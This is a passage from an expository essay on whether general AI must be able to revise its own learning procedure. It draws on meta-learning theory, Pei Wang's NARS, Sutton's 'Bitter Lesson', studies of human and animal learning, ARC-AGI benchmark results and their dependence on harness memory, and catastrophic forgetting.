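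Converting a learning algorithm by hand only reproduces an algorithm that somebody already has. In memory-based meta-learning, training finds one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (this is Jane Wang, not Pei), describe it as one learning system that gradually improves the learning of another, an idea they trace to work in the 1990s and to a 2001 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues. For a network that makes predictions, the process goes as follows:

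1. The training software picks a task at random from a large collection and does not tell the network which one it is.
2. It resets the network's memory to a fixed starting value.
3. The network works through a sequence from the task and predicts each observation from the earlier ones. Its memory changes as it goes, but its weights do not.
4. The software measures the total error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
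5. After repeating this for a great many tasks, the developers freeze the weights and give the network a new task.

Steps 1 to 4 are the outer loop. Because the network does not know the task in advance, it can do well only if its weights make its memory store clues about which task it is facing. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent trained in a single maze learns the way through it, but training in many mazes produces a general strategy for exploring new ones.

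The training software usually measures error by log loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is:

P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past), summing over every task in the collection

The ideal predictor averages the predictions that would be right for each task, giving more weight to tasks that fit the evidence so far. This is Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating probabilities. Training pushes the network's outputs toward those that Bayesian inference would give, without requiring the network to calculate the probabilities explicitly.

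### Learning which slot machine pays

In a two-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing their odds. Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a coin toss before each visit to the casino decides which is which. Here the training software would adjust the weights to increase winnings rather than to reduce prediction errors.

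A network that had trained on thousands of visits might use one number, *m*, as its memory. *m* starts at 0. It goes up by 1 after a win on machine A or a loss on machine B, and down by 1 after a loss on A or a win on B. The network plays B if *m* is below zero and A otherwise. On a visit when B is the better machine, it might do this:

| Play | *m* before | Machine | Result | *m* after | Probability that B is better |
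|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | Loss | −1 | 80% |
| 2 | −1 | B | Win | −2 | 94% |
| 3 | −2 | B | Loss | −1 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | B | Win | −2 | 94% |
| 5 | −2 | B | Win | −3 | 98% |

The network switched machines after losing the first play, and it would have stayed with A if it had won. The same weights produce both behaviours. Over ten plays, this rule wins 7.2 times on average, compared with 5 for always choosing A.

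Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with the best possible agents on a number of prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike and had a similar internal structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. This is good evidence that frozen weights can carry out a learning algorithm that training discovered. The evidence is limited to tasks for which researchers could work out the best possible strategy, which nobody can do for internet text.

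*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses the same theory to explain in-context learning. It concludes that a network with enough capacity, trained to full convergence, makes the best possible adaptive predictions through its activity alone. Neither condition is certain to hold. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves that an optimal predictor needs memory, but notes that a network with memory may be unable to represent that predictor with any weights, and that training may not find the right weights even if they exist.

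### When the world differs from the training tasks

The bandit network does badly if the machines swap odds during a visit. If B is the better machine, *m* will be about −12 after 20 plays. If the machines then swap, *m* rises by an average of 0.6 per play, so the network keeps choosing the wrong machine for about 20 more plays. After 1,000 plays without a swap, it would take about 1,000 more to switch machines. The assumption that the machines never swap is built into the weights, and nothing that happens in the casino can change it.

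A defender of fixed procedures would train the network on visits in which the machines do swap. If the machines swap at random about once in 20 plays, the best player is never more than about 93% sure which is better, and two losses in a row are enough to make it try the other machine. That player also follows a fixed rule, so the failure came from a poor choice of training tasks.

Ortega and colleagues give a formula that shows how far this defence holds. It compares the ideal predictor with a predictor built for that specific task. However long the task lasts, the ideal predictor's total extra log loss is at most log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the probability of the task in the training collection. This is 1 bit if the task was one of two equally likely ones and about 20 bits if it was one in a million, so preparing for a huge range of tasks adds little loss. But if the task was not in the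 collection, P is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

People choose the training tasks, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights, and they decide when to stop training. If the world moves outside the range of those tasks, people have to run the outer loop again, so the frozen network is not enough by itself. Bruiger (2021) goes much further in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, arguing that an AI's intelligence really belongs to its creators unless the AI is an artificial organism. That argument would also disqualify the Gödel machine, which can modify itself, so it doesn't support self-modification in particular.

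Developers could also leave the outer loop running while the system is in use. The weights would keep changing, and the way the network learns from wins and losses would change with them. But the rule for adjusting the weights would still be the one people wrote.

### Wang's constant core

Wang calls his design NARS, for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It stores knowledge as statements in a formal language and derives new ones with a fixed set of inference rules. Each statement has a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. In the default setting, confidence is *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the number of pieces of evidence.

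*Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes a run in which NARS is told that Michael sold a car and then became rich. It concludes, with a confidence of only 0.31, that people who sell cars become rich. When the researchers give it the goal of being rich, it derives the goal of selling a car. Such mistakes are common, and NARS corrects them by collecting more evidence and applying the same unchanged rules that produced them. If four clear cases came in, and only one of the sellers became rich, the belief would have a frequency of 1/4 and a confidence of 4/5.

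Wang's texts, taken together, allow much more change than the phrase "constant core" suggests.

| Part of NARS | Can experience change it? |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and concepts | Yes, including beliefs that the designers put in |
| Skills | Yes, by combining basic actions and learning to use outside tools |
| Goals | Yes, because goals that NARS derives from its original ones can come to conflict with them and sometimes win |
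| Attention | Partly, since NARS can decide to doubt a belief or to dwell on a concept |
| Control settings | Only in simple ways, such as tuning some parameters |
| Inference rules, grammar and basic control code | No |

Wang objects to letting experience rewrite a system's inference rules and control code, but he accepts other kinds of self-modification. One important kind is a system changing its own goals. *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats this drift of goals, which Wang calls "alienation", as a source of originality. Wang (2011), in *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, describes NARS as programming itself because it puts together its own solutions at run time. He adds that a system could program itself by editing its source code, but that this is often not the most reliable or efficient way. He leaves open that the inference rules and control code may change one day through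 something like evolution, which he considers a separate topic from intelligence.

Wang's main argument is that a system that rewrites its rules needs further rules to guide the rewriting, so the top level has to stay fixed. But this shows only that each rewrite must follow some rule in force at the time, not that the same rule must apply forever. A parliament can use its voting procedure to adopt a new one, and the Gödel machine can use its proof searcher to approve a replacement for that searcher, so only the hardware has to stay the same.

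Wang and colleagues have a better argument against designs like the Gödel machine. These designs assume that a system can be sure a change is an improvement and can do the computation needed to find out. Wang thinks a system in the real world never has enough knowledge or time for either. An opponent could answer that NARS revises its beliefs without being sure, so it could tentatively revise its inference rules in the same way. Wang would presumably reply that a bad inference rule affects all of the system's conclusions, rather than the few affected by a bad belief, and that these include the conclusions the system would need in order to notice the mistake.

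Thórisson, Wang and colleagues think a traditional hand-coded program is unlikely to reach human-level general intelligence, because a system that must handle many kinds of task has to modify itself in more fundamental ways than ordinary software can. However, they warn that a self-programming system can go wrong in more ways, and may do worse than an ordinary program if it lacks good guiding principles. They describe each feature they compare as making a system more or less general, and avoid calling any of them "necessary" for general AI.

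Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, still describes NARS as depending on a single core technique, with outside tools optional. The runs that Wang and colleagues published in 2018, which consist of a few sentences about cars, trash and wolves, show that a fixed set of rules can revise beliefs and goals. It is still unknown whether these rules are enough for general intelligence.

### Sutton's case for simple methods

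Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs and lost to simpler methods that used far more computing power. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks search and learning are the methods that keep improving as computing power grows. He advises researchers to build in only such general methods and let the system discover the rest.

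Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 70 on some test, however fast its computer is. A simple learner scores 40 at first and gains 5 points each time its computing power doubles. It matches the expert program after six doublings, with 64 times its original computing power, and overtakes it with further doublings. On this view, researchers who meanwhile design a machine that can revise how it learns may be adding complexity that a larger computer would make unnecessary.

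But a hand-designed learning rule is also built-in human knowledge. If search and learning can find better chess moves than experts, they may also find better learning rules, which is the aim of meta-learning. Sutton's argument therefore supports using computation to improve the learning procedure at least as much as it supports keeping the procedure fixed. In the history he describes, people also changed the general method many times. Speech recognition, for example, moved from the statistical models that won in the 1970s to deep neural networks. His examples are strong evidence against building facts about a task into a system, but they do not show that any one learning method can stay fixed indefinitely.

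### Where the learning procedure begins

Thórisson and colleagues distinguish three levels of self-programming. At level one, a system builds programs from a fixed set of basic actions. At level two, it also creates new basic actions, and at level three, it changes the principles by which it does both. They add that some program also controls the changes at level three, so the series has to stop somewhere. Defenders and opponents of fixed procedures can therefore always cite such a system in their favor, because the program where the series stops is fixed and the levels above it change.

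In the casino example, the outer loop creates the rule for updating *m*, and a fixed formula for adjusting weights controls the outer loop. Training revised the rule many times but never the formula, so whether the learning procedure is fixed depends on which of the two the term refers to. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang denies that learning in NARS follows an algorithm at all, since he considers it just the long-term effect of reasoning, though in 2011 he conceded that NARS follows algorithms at a lower level of description.

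As with the temperature tracker, much of the dispute is about where to draw a boundary. If "the learning procedure" means whatever ultimately controls all the changes, every program has a fixed one unless someone changes it from outside, and even a Gödel machine runs on fixed hardware. If it means the habits and strategies a system uses to learn, a system with a fixed core can store these as data and revise them.

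The two sides would still disagree about whether a general system will meet conditions that require changing parts of it that experience cannot change, and about who would make that change. The network that relied on the machines never swapping needed such a change, while the one trained on swapping machines did not, although both had frozen weights. To compare two designs without settling what to call their parts, a tester could change the conditions in a way that neither group of designers had planned for, then measure how long each system takes to regain its earlier learning speed and how much help it needs from people.

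## What human and animal learning shows

People on every side of these disputes appeal to human beings, the only agreed example of general intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to learn, we would expect people who do well on intelligence tests to learn faster than others. Psychologists have tested this for about a century, and their results depend a good deal on what people had to learn. If a general system must be able to revise how it learns, we would also expect people to be able to do so. Whether people have this ability depends on which brain processes we count as their learning procedure.

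### Woodrow's practice experiment

Guilford (1967), in *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, describes the idea that intelligence is the ability to learn as the leading historical conception. Herbert Woodrow once held this view, defining intelligence in 1921 as "the capacity to acquire capacity". But Woodrow (1938), in *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement With Practice*, reported experimental results that counted against it.

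Fifty-six people practised seven tasks for 39 days. They added rows of numbers, replaced letters with digits from a key, reproduced patterns of dots from memory, solved anagrams, crossed out vowels under complicated instructions, judged lengths on a rod, and drew small five-line "gates" as fast as they could. They also took several intelligence tests.

Most participants got much better. The average score for adding, for example, rose from 47 to 86. But people with high intelligence scores improved little more than anyone else. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between intelligence scores and gains was negligible for six of the tasks and reached 0.38 for crossing out vowels.

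Woodrow then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. He found no factor common to the gains on all seven tasks. Someone who improved a lot at drawing gates, for instance, was not especially likely to improve at judging lengths. This is a problem for the learning view because it suggests that "the ability to learn" may be several abilities. By 1946 Woodrow had concluded that intelligence and the ability to improve with practice were not the same.

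### Why gain scores can mislead

Woodrow measured learning by a gain score, the final score minus the initial one. Every test score contains some error from luck, tiredness and so on, and a test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose the scores on a test have a variance of 100, of which 80 is real and 20 is error, so the reliability is 0.8. People take the test before and after practice, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. The gains then have a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 70 = 60, of which 40 is error. Only a third of the variation in gains is real, because subtraction cancels much of what the two scores share but keeps the errors of both. In general, when both tests have the same spread and reliability:

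reliability of the gain = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *r* is the reliability of each test and *c* is the correlation between them.

Unreliable gain scores hide real relationships. In this example, if people's true gains correlated 0.4 with intelligence, the measured correlation would be at most 0.4 × √(1/3), or about 0.23. Because Woodrow had only 56 people, he treated any correlation below 0.26 as probably insignificant, so he would have dismissed this one. Because of problems like these, Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, recommended procedures that avoid estimating change for individuals.

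Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, think the textbooks overstated the unreliability of gain scores. The simple formula assumes that scores are equally spread out before and after practice, the assumption that makes gains look least reliable. Practice often widens the spread. In Woodrow's adding task the standard deviation rose from 11.3 to 21.2, and by averaging several days' scores he got reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.98. Even if the initial and final scores correlated at 0.8, the gains would have a reliability of about 0.90. Unreliability may well explain weak results in shorter experiments, but it explains very little of Woodrow's result.

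Woodrow's other caution, which is harder to dismiss, is that going from 90 to 95 points may take much more improvement than going from 40 to 45. He expected that a scale with equal steps of ability would considerably change his conclusions about gains. His tasks were also mostly drills. Drawing gates takes little understanding, for example, and intelligence was most clearly related to gains on the task with complicated instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that intelligence is not the rate of improvement at just any task, but weaker evidence about how intelligence relates to learning a new subject.

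### Whether students learn at the same rate

In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues tried a different method on 27 sets of records from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The records covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students. Instead of subtracting two scores, they fitted a line to each student's whole series of attempts, as Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, explain:

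log-odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier attempts at the skill

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A typical student began at 65% right and gained 0.09 in log-odds per attempt, enough to raise 65% to about 67%. Students differed widely in where they started but very little in how fast they improved.

| What varies | Attempts to reach 80% right, lower student (25th percentile) | Higher student (75th percentile) |
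|---|---|---|
| Starting level | About 13 | About 4 |
| Learning rate | About 8 | About 7 |

Carnegie Mellon University, where Koedinger works, announced the result under the title *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern in more than 15,000 students in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports it for general chemistry. If the pattern holds up, Pei Wang was wrong, at least for school subjects, to think that how skilled people are is a fair guide to how fast they learn. Their skill would mostly reflect how much they had already practiced.

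There are good reasons to doubt this, though. The gap in learning rates between the 25th and 75th percentiles is 0.018, which is a fifth of the typical rate. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that the method leaves out whatever students learn from the lesson before the practice problems. Suppose two students know nothing about a topic. One follows the lesson and starts practising at 80% accuracy, while the other takes in little and starts at 50%. If their log-odds then rise equally with each attempt, the model gives them the same learning rate and counts what the first student learned much faster during the lesson as "initial knowledge".

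Lee and colleagues found another weakness. Learning curves flatten, so a line fitted to a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to three hundred. In one online course, only 16% of practice sequences were longer than ten attempts, but they contained 80% of the data. When Lee and colleagues refitted the model to the first ten attempts only, the estimated spread in learning rates grew in 18 of 20 datasets, by a median of 118% across all 20, while the spread in starting levels barely changed. How much students differ in learning rate remains unknown, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the larger estimate is correct, because their fits use the same approximate model on differently selected data.

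### Learning tasks that do go with intelligence

Some learning tasks are related to intelligence. In *Learning of three-term contingencies correlates with Raven scores*, undergraduates learned word lists in which they had to connect a stimulus, a response and an outcome. Their learning speed correlated at about 0.5 with their scores on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with patterns. Their success at learning simple word pairs and plain lists did not correlate significantly with Raven scores.

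At the other extreme, people learn some things without noticing. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* describes four experiments in which people learned movement sequences this way. All of them learned, but nobody was consistently better at it than the rest, even though the same people differed reliably in processing speed and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it).

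Learning tasks may correlate with intelligence only because hard ones load working memory. Ackerman (2005) quotes a claim that learning ability does not correlate with general mental ability once researchers control for working memory. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) found otherwise in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*. In *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, Tamez, Myerson and Hale studied adults aged 30 to 80 and fitted a model in which working memory affects reasoning partly through learning.

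So intelligence correlates with deliberate learning of complicated material, and much less with learning by drill or forming unconscious habits. Even for deliberate learning, a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in Raven scores unexplained, which is too much for intelligence tests and learning tasks to measure the same thing.

However, none of these studies can settle the definition of intelligence, because they compare people with one another. If everybody learned at the same rate, learning rate would not correlate with anything, yet the ability to learn would still distinguish people from calculators. The results show that testers who want to measure "the ability to learn" have to say which kind of learning they mean, and should not expect one number to measure every kind.

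### Monkeys that learned how to learn

In 1949, Harry Harlow published the classic evidence that animals can get better at learning itself. He showed monkeys two different objects, one of which always had food under it, whether it was on the left or the right. After a number of trials, he replaced both objects and began a new problem. Eight monkeys worked through 344 of these problems.

On the early problems the monkeys improved slowly, over many trials. By the end, when given a problem with new objects, they chose correctly on the second trial more than nine times in ten. The first choice could only be a guess, so they were learning nearly everything they could from one trial. They behaved as if they were following a rule to stay with an object that had food under it and otherwise switch to the other one. Harlow called the result a "learning set".

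Experience with many problems made the monkeys faster at learning new ones, which is meta-learning. But they might have learned the rule in the same slow way as any other habit, with no change in how their brains form habits.

Jane Wang and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2018. In their account, the brain chemical dopamine signals when a reward is better or worse than expected, and these signals slowly adjust the synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Over many tasks, the adjustments produce a network whose ongoing activity is a second, much faster learning procedure, much as training does in memory-based meta-learning. They trained an artificial network on a version of Harlow's problems and froze its weights, and it still solved new problems after one trial. In another simulation, a frozen network adjusted its choices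 faster when the odds of reward changed often than when they were stable.

A simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that brains use it. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues reported more direct evidence in 2023. They trained mice on a choice task in which the better option kept changing, and blocked a form of synaptic change in part of the mice's prefrontal cortex. Blocking it during training prevented the mice from improving their strategy from session to session. Mice that were already expert still learned from trial to trial under the same block, so they no longer needed that kind of synaptic change to learn quickly, as the theory predicts.

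### Synapses that change how they change

Brains also adjust learning at a lower level. Neuroscientists use the word metaplasticity for cases in which earlier activity changes how readily a synapse will strengthen or weaken later. An influential model, which Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro published in 1982, has this form:

change in the synapse ∝ input × activity × (activity − threshold)

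Activity is how strongly the receiving cell responds. The synapse strengthens when activity is above the threshold and weakens when it is below. The threshold moves because it is the recent average of the activity squared. If a cell has been steadily active at a level of 2, its threshold is 4, and a burst of 6 strengthens the synapse in proportion to 6 × (6 − 4) = 12. If the cell has been steadily active at a level of 3, its threshold is 9, and the same burst weakens the synapse in proportion to 6 × (6 − 9) = −18.

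Experiments support the general idea. Alfredo Kirkwood and colleagues found in 1996 that synapses in the visual cortex strengthened more readily in rats raised in darkness than in rats raised in light, and that two days of light reversed the effect.

Experience therefore changes how these synapses learn, which is fair evidence that brains revise their learning procedure. In the model, though, the formula that moves the threshold never changes. The brain resembles the temperature tracker that tunes its own *a*, rather than a program that could replace the formula with a new one.

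### The argument from the human case

People can change much about how they learn. A medical student may switch from rereading her notes to testing herself, start a card index, or study statistics to judge which treatments work. But she can't choose the rule by which her synapses change. Drugs may affect how readily synapses change, but taking one is far from rewriting the rule.

Defenders of a fixed learning procedure can therefore argue that general intelligence does not require the ability to rewrite one's most basic learning rules, because people have general intelligence and cannot do this. This counterexample is very hard to reject. Someone could avoid it by counting a change of study habits as self-modification, but the requirement would then be easy to meet, since NARS can also revise its skills even though its inference rules are fixed.

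People have fixed basic learning rules but very flexible strategies built on them, so they are no evidence that a system could do without revising its strategies. Harlow's monkeys would have remained slow learners if they had been unable to revise theirs. The human case also shows that some fixed set of basic rules is good enough, but not that engineers have found one. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's rules, and a machine with worse ones might need someone or something to improve them.

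One person alone is not very general. Most of what people can do comes from a civilisation whose members constantly revise its methods of inquiry. Writing, controlled experiments and statistics all changed how people learn, which makes revising methods look more important. But people made these changes with brains whose basic learning rules probably stayed much the same, so the changes do not support the claim that a system must be able to rewrite those rules.

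People have never been able to rewrite their own learning rules, so their failure to do it is no evidence that it would be useless to a machine. Evolution shaped human learning for a creature that gathers experience through one body over several decades, and a machine that reads a million documents in a day may do better under different rules. Unlike a brain, a program can also copy itself, change the learning rule in the copy, compare the two and delete the worse one. If it edits its only working version instead, a bad change could destroy its ability to learn, a risk that people avoid only because they cannot edit their own synapses.

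## Whether a model with frozen weights can master something new

Learning a new game slightly changes a person's synapses. A language model with frozen weights can keep what it learns about the game only in its current input or in notes that its scaffold saves. If such a model can master tasks unlike those in its training, there is less reason to think that general AI must change its weights during use, and even less to think it must revise its learning procedure.

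Cotter and Conwell proved that networks with fixed weights can learn in principle. The ARC benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, test how well today's models do it. The best models now solve nearly all the tasks in them. These scores are strong evidence that frozen models can solve new tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether the models can still do those tasks a month later or learn the next task faster, which are separate abilities.

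### What the ARC benchmarks ask for

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to keep only the shape with a hole in it. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another, and the organisers keep the test puzzles secret. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

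Even if the test puzzles are kept secret so that a system can't memorise the answers, it can still search for them. A program can try thousands of combinations of simple operations, such as "rotate" and "recolour", until one fits all the examples. In a 2020 competition, programs of roughly this kind could together solve about half of the hidden puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that it did so by trying known operations on a massive scale. That method works on grid puzzles, where wrong guesses do no harm, but not in surgery, where a failed attempt can injure the patient.

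ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grids but makes this kind of search harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the benchmark's target as "compositional complexity". A puzzle may apply several rules at once, or use one part of the grid to show which rule applies in another. The organisers test commercial models on a "semi-private" set because the puzzles have to pass through the companies' servers. They keep a fully private set for competition entries, which run without internet access.

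Even hidden puzzles can resemble what a model has already seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the benchmarks, concluded that models reasoned well mainly in areas their training had covered. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, matched numbers to colours as ARC puzzles do, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours. Its training had probably included many ARC puzzles, so the format was familiar, but it still had to find the rule of each new one.

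ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player might press a button, see a bar get longer, and have to work out both what the button does and why a longer bar could be useful. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that each game in the preview version had eight to ten levels and that every level added something new, so a player had to remember what it had learned on earlier levels.

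The preview allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, enough to find many solutions by blind trial and error, and used the number of actions only to break ties. The final version makes the number of actions part of the score. It also keeps most of its games hidden, which seems to matter, since one entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

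### From 3% to nearly 100%

In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best competition entry had reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle, and the best commercial model had reached 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster. The best score at its release was about 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for that model, depending on the harness. Faisal's (2026) news report on the competition results, *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for later models that differ in the same way.

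| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but the figures it lists for the other three recent models match their Provider Adapter runs.

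These percentages compare the number of actions a player used with a human baseline, so a player who takes extra actions to finish a level loses marks. They are not shares of games solved. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored higher, at 62.7%, but on a different set of games.

ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions on each level among those who finished. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. This is direct evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs.

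It is weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet defines it. Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games in training, and his formula would count any relevant knowledge it gained that way. Counting actions also leaves out the computation done between them. A run over the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter cost between about $17,000 and $23,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

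### What the harness lets a model remember

Astra had the same weights under both harnesses, so the 37-point gap came from what each harness preserved between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame of the game is a 64-by-64 grid, or 4,096 characters if each cell takes one, so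 at most about 42 frames fit. By its hundredth move, the model could no longer see what had happened in its first fifty.

When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point to the same conclusion. The explanation is also plausible, because a player who forgets her plan after each move will waste moves.

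The amount of reasoning also affected scores much more under the Standard harness. There, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the adapter than at full effort in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain presumably came from a better record of the game. It is hard to be sure, because ARC Prize reports results only for the two features together.

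Models also differ in how well they manage with only their own notes. In November, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness but trailed it slightly in ARC Prize's main list. Taking good notes is a skill, and Astra used a kind of shorthand algebra to record where each object was, what each control did and which steps remained. In another harness, which let it write and run code, Astra built a maze solver for one game, added a combat program when guards appeared, then added one to predict where patrols would go.

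Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* goes further, reporting that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. ARC Prize still lists Opus 5 at 30.16%. If the company's claim is right, in July Opus 5 mainly lacked a good way to keep track of the game, and its weights didn't need to change.

Which score to use depends on the question. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% figure is better for judging what a frozen model can learn when its memory works as its developers intended. ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

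### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step change in what the best models can do, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it released the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most of what people do for a living, the games are small and have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

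Critics of AI sceptics may see this as another case of a new obstacle appearing after each success, a pattern Chen and colleagues complained about in *Nature*. ARC Prize openly works this way. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and builds each benchmark to measure whatever gap remains. By this standard, AI reaches AGI when nobody can design a fair test that people pass and AI fails. The standard is coherent, but one benchmark can show only that a particular gap has closed. The next one, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require new ideas instead of new applications of known ones, according to Faisal.

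### What is left after the game ends

Both harnesses carry notes forward only within one game. When Astra finishes a game and starts another conversation, its weights are the same as before its first game and its notes are gone. If it played the same game again, it would have to relearn everything, including the patrols and controls. The ARC scores therefore don't measure whether a model keeps what it learns after a game ends.

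A scaffold can save the notes in a file. This is often enough for facts, such as which compiler a library needs, but notes accumulate. An office assistant that wrote 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) of lessons each working day would have a million tokens after five years. It would then have to summarise them and lose detail, or search them and risk missing a relevant one. Some skills are also hard to write down, so a new radiologist learns much more from ten thousand scans than from a page of advice.

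Changing the weights avoids these limits because the knowledge becomes part of how the network responds to every input. Niu and colleagues think it is getting harder to defend the assumption that a fixed model can handle whatever comes up in use, since users, environments and tasks all change. But adding new knowledge to the weights can destroy old knowledge.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that training a neural network on something new can make it lose what it learned earlier. They trained a small network on sums that involved the number one, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right, and then trained it on sums with the number two. It learned the new sums, but after a single round of the new training it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Researchers call this sudden and nearly total loss catastrophic forgetting.

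A network with two weights is enough to see why it happens. Its output is

*w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the network has learned it with both weights at 1. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect that output, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now gets task B right but outputs 4 on task A.

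The network could do both tasks, because weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer to each. Training on B didn't find these weights because the data for B contained no sign that performance on A had got worse. Training does find them if the developers alternate examples of A and B, a remedy called replay. Replay works well, but the system must keep its old data, or a substitute for it, and use computing time on it whenever it learns something new.

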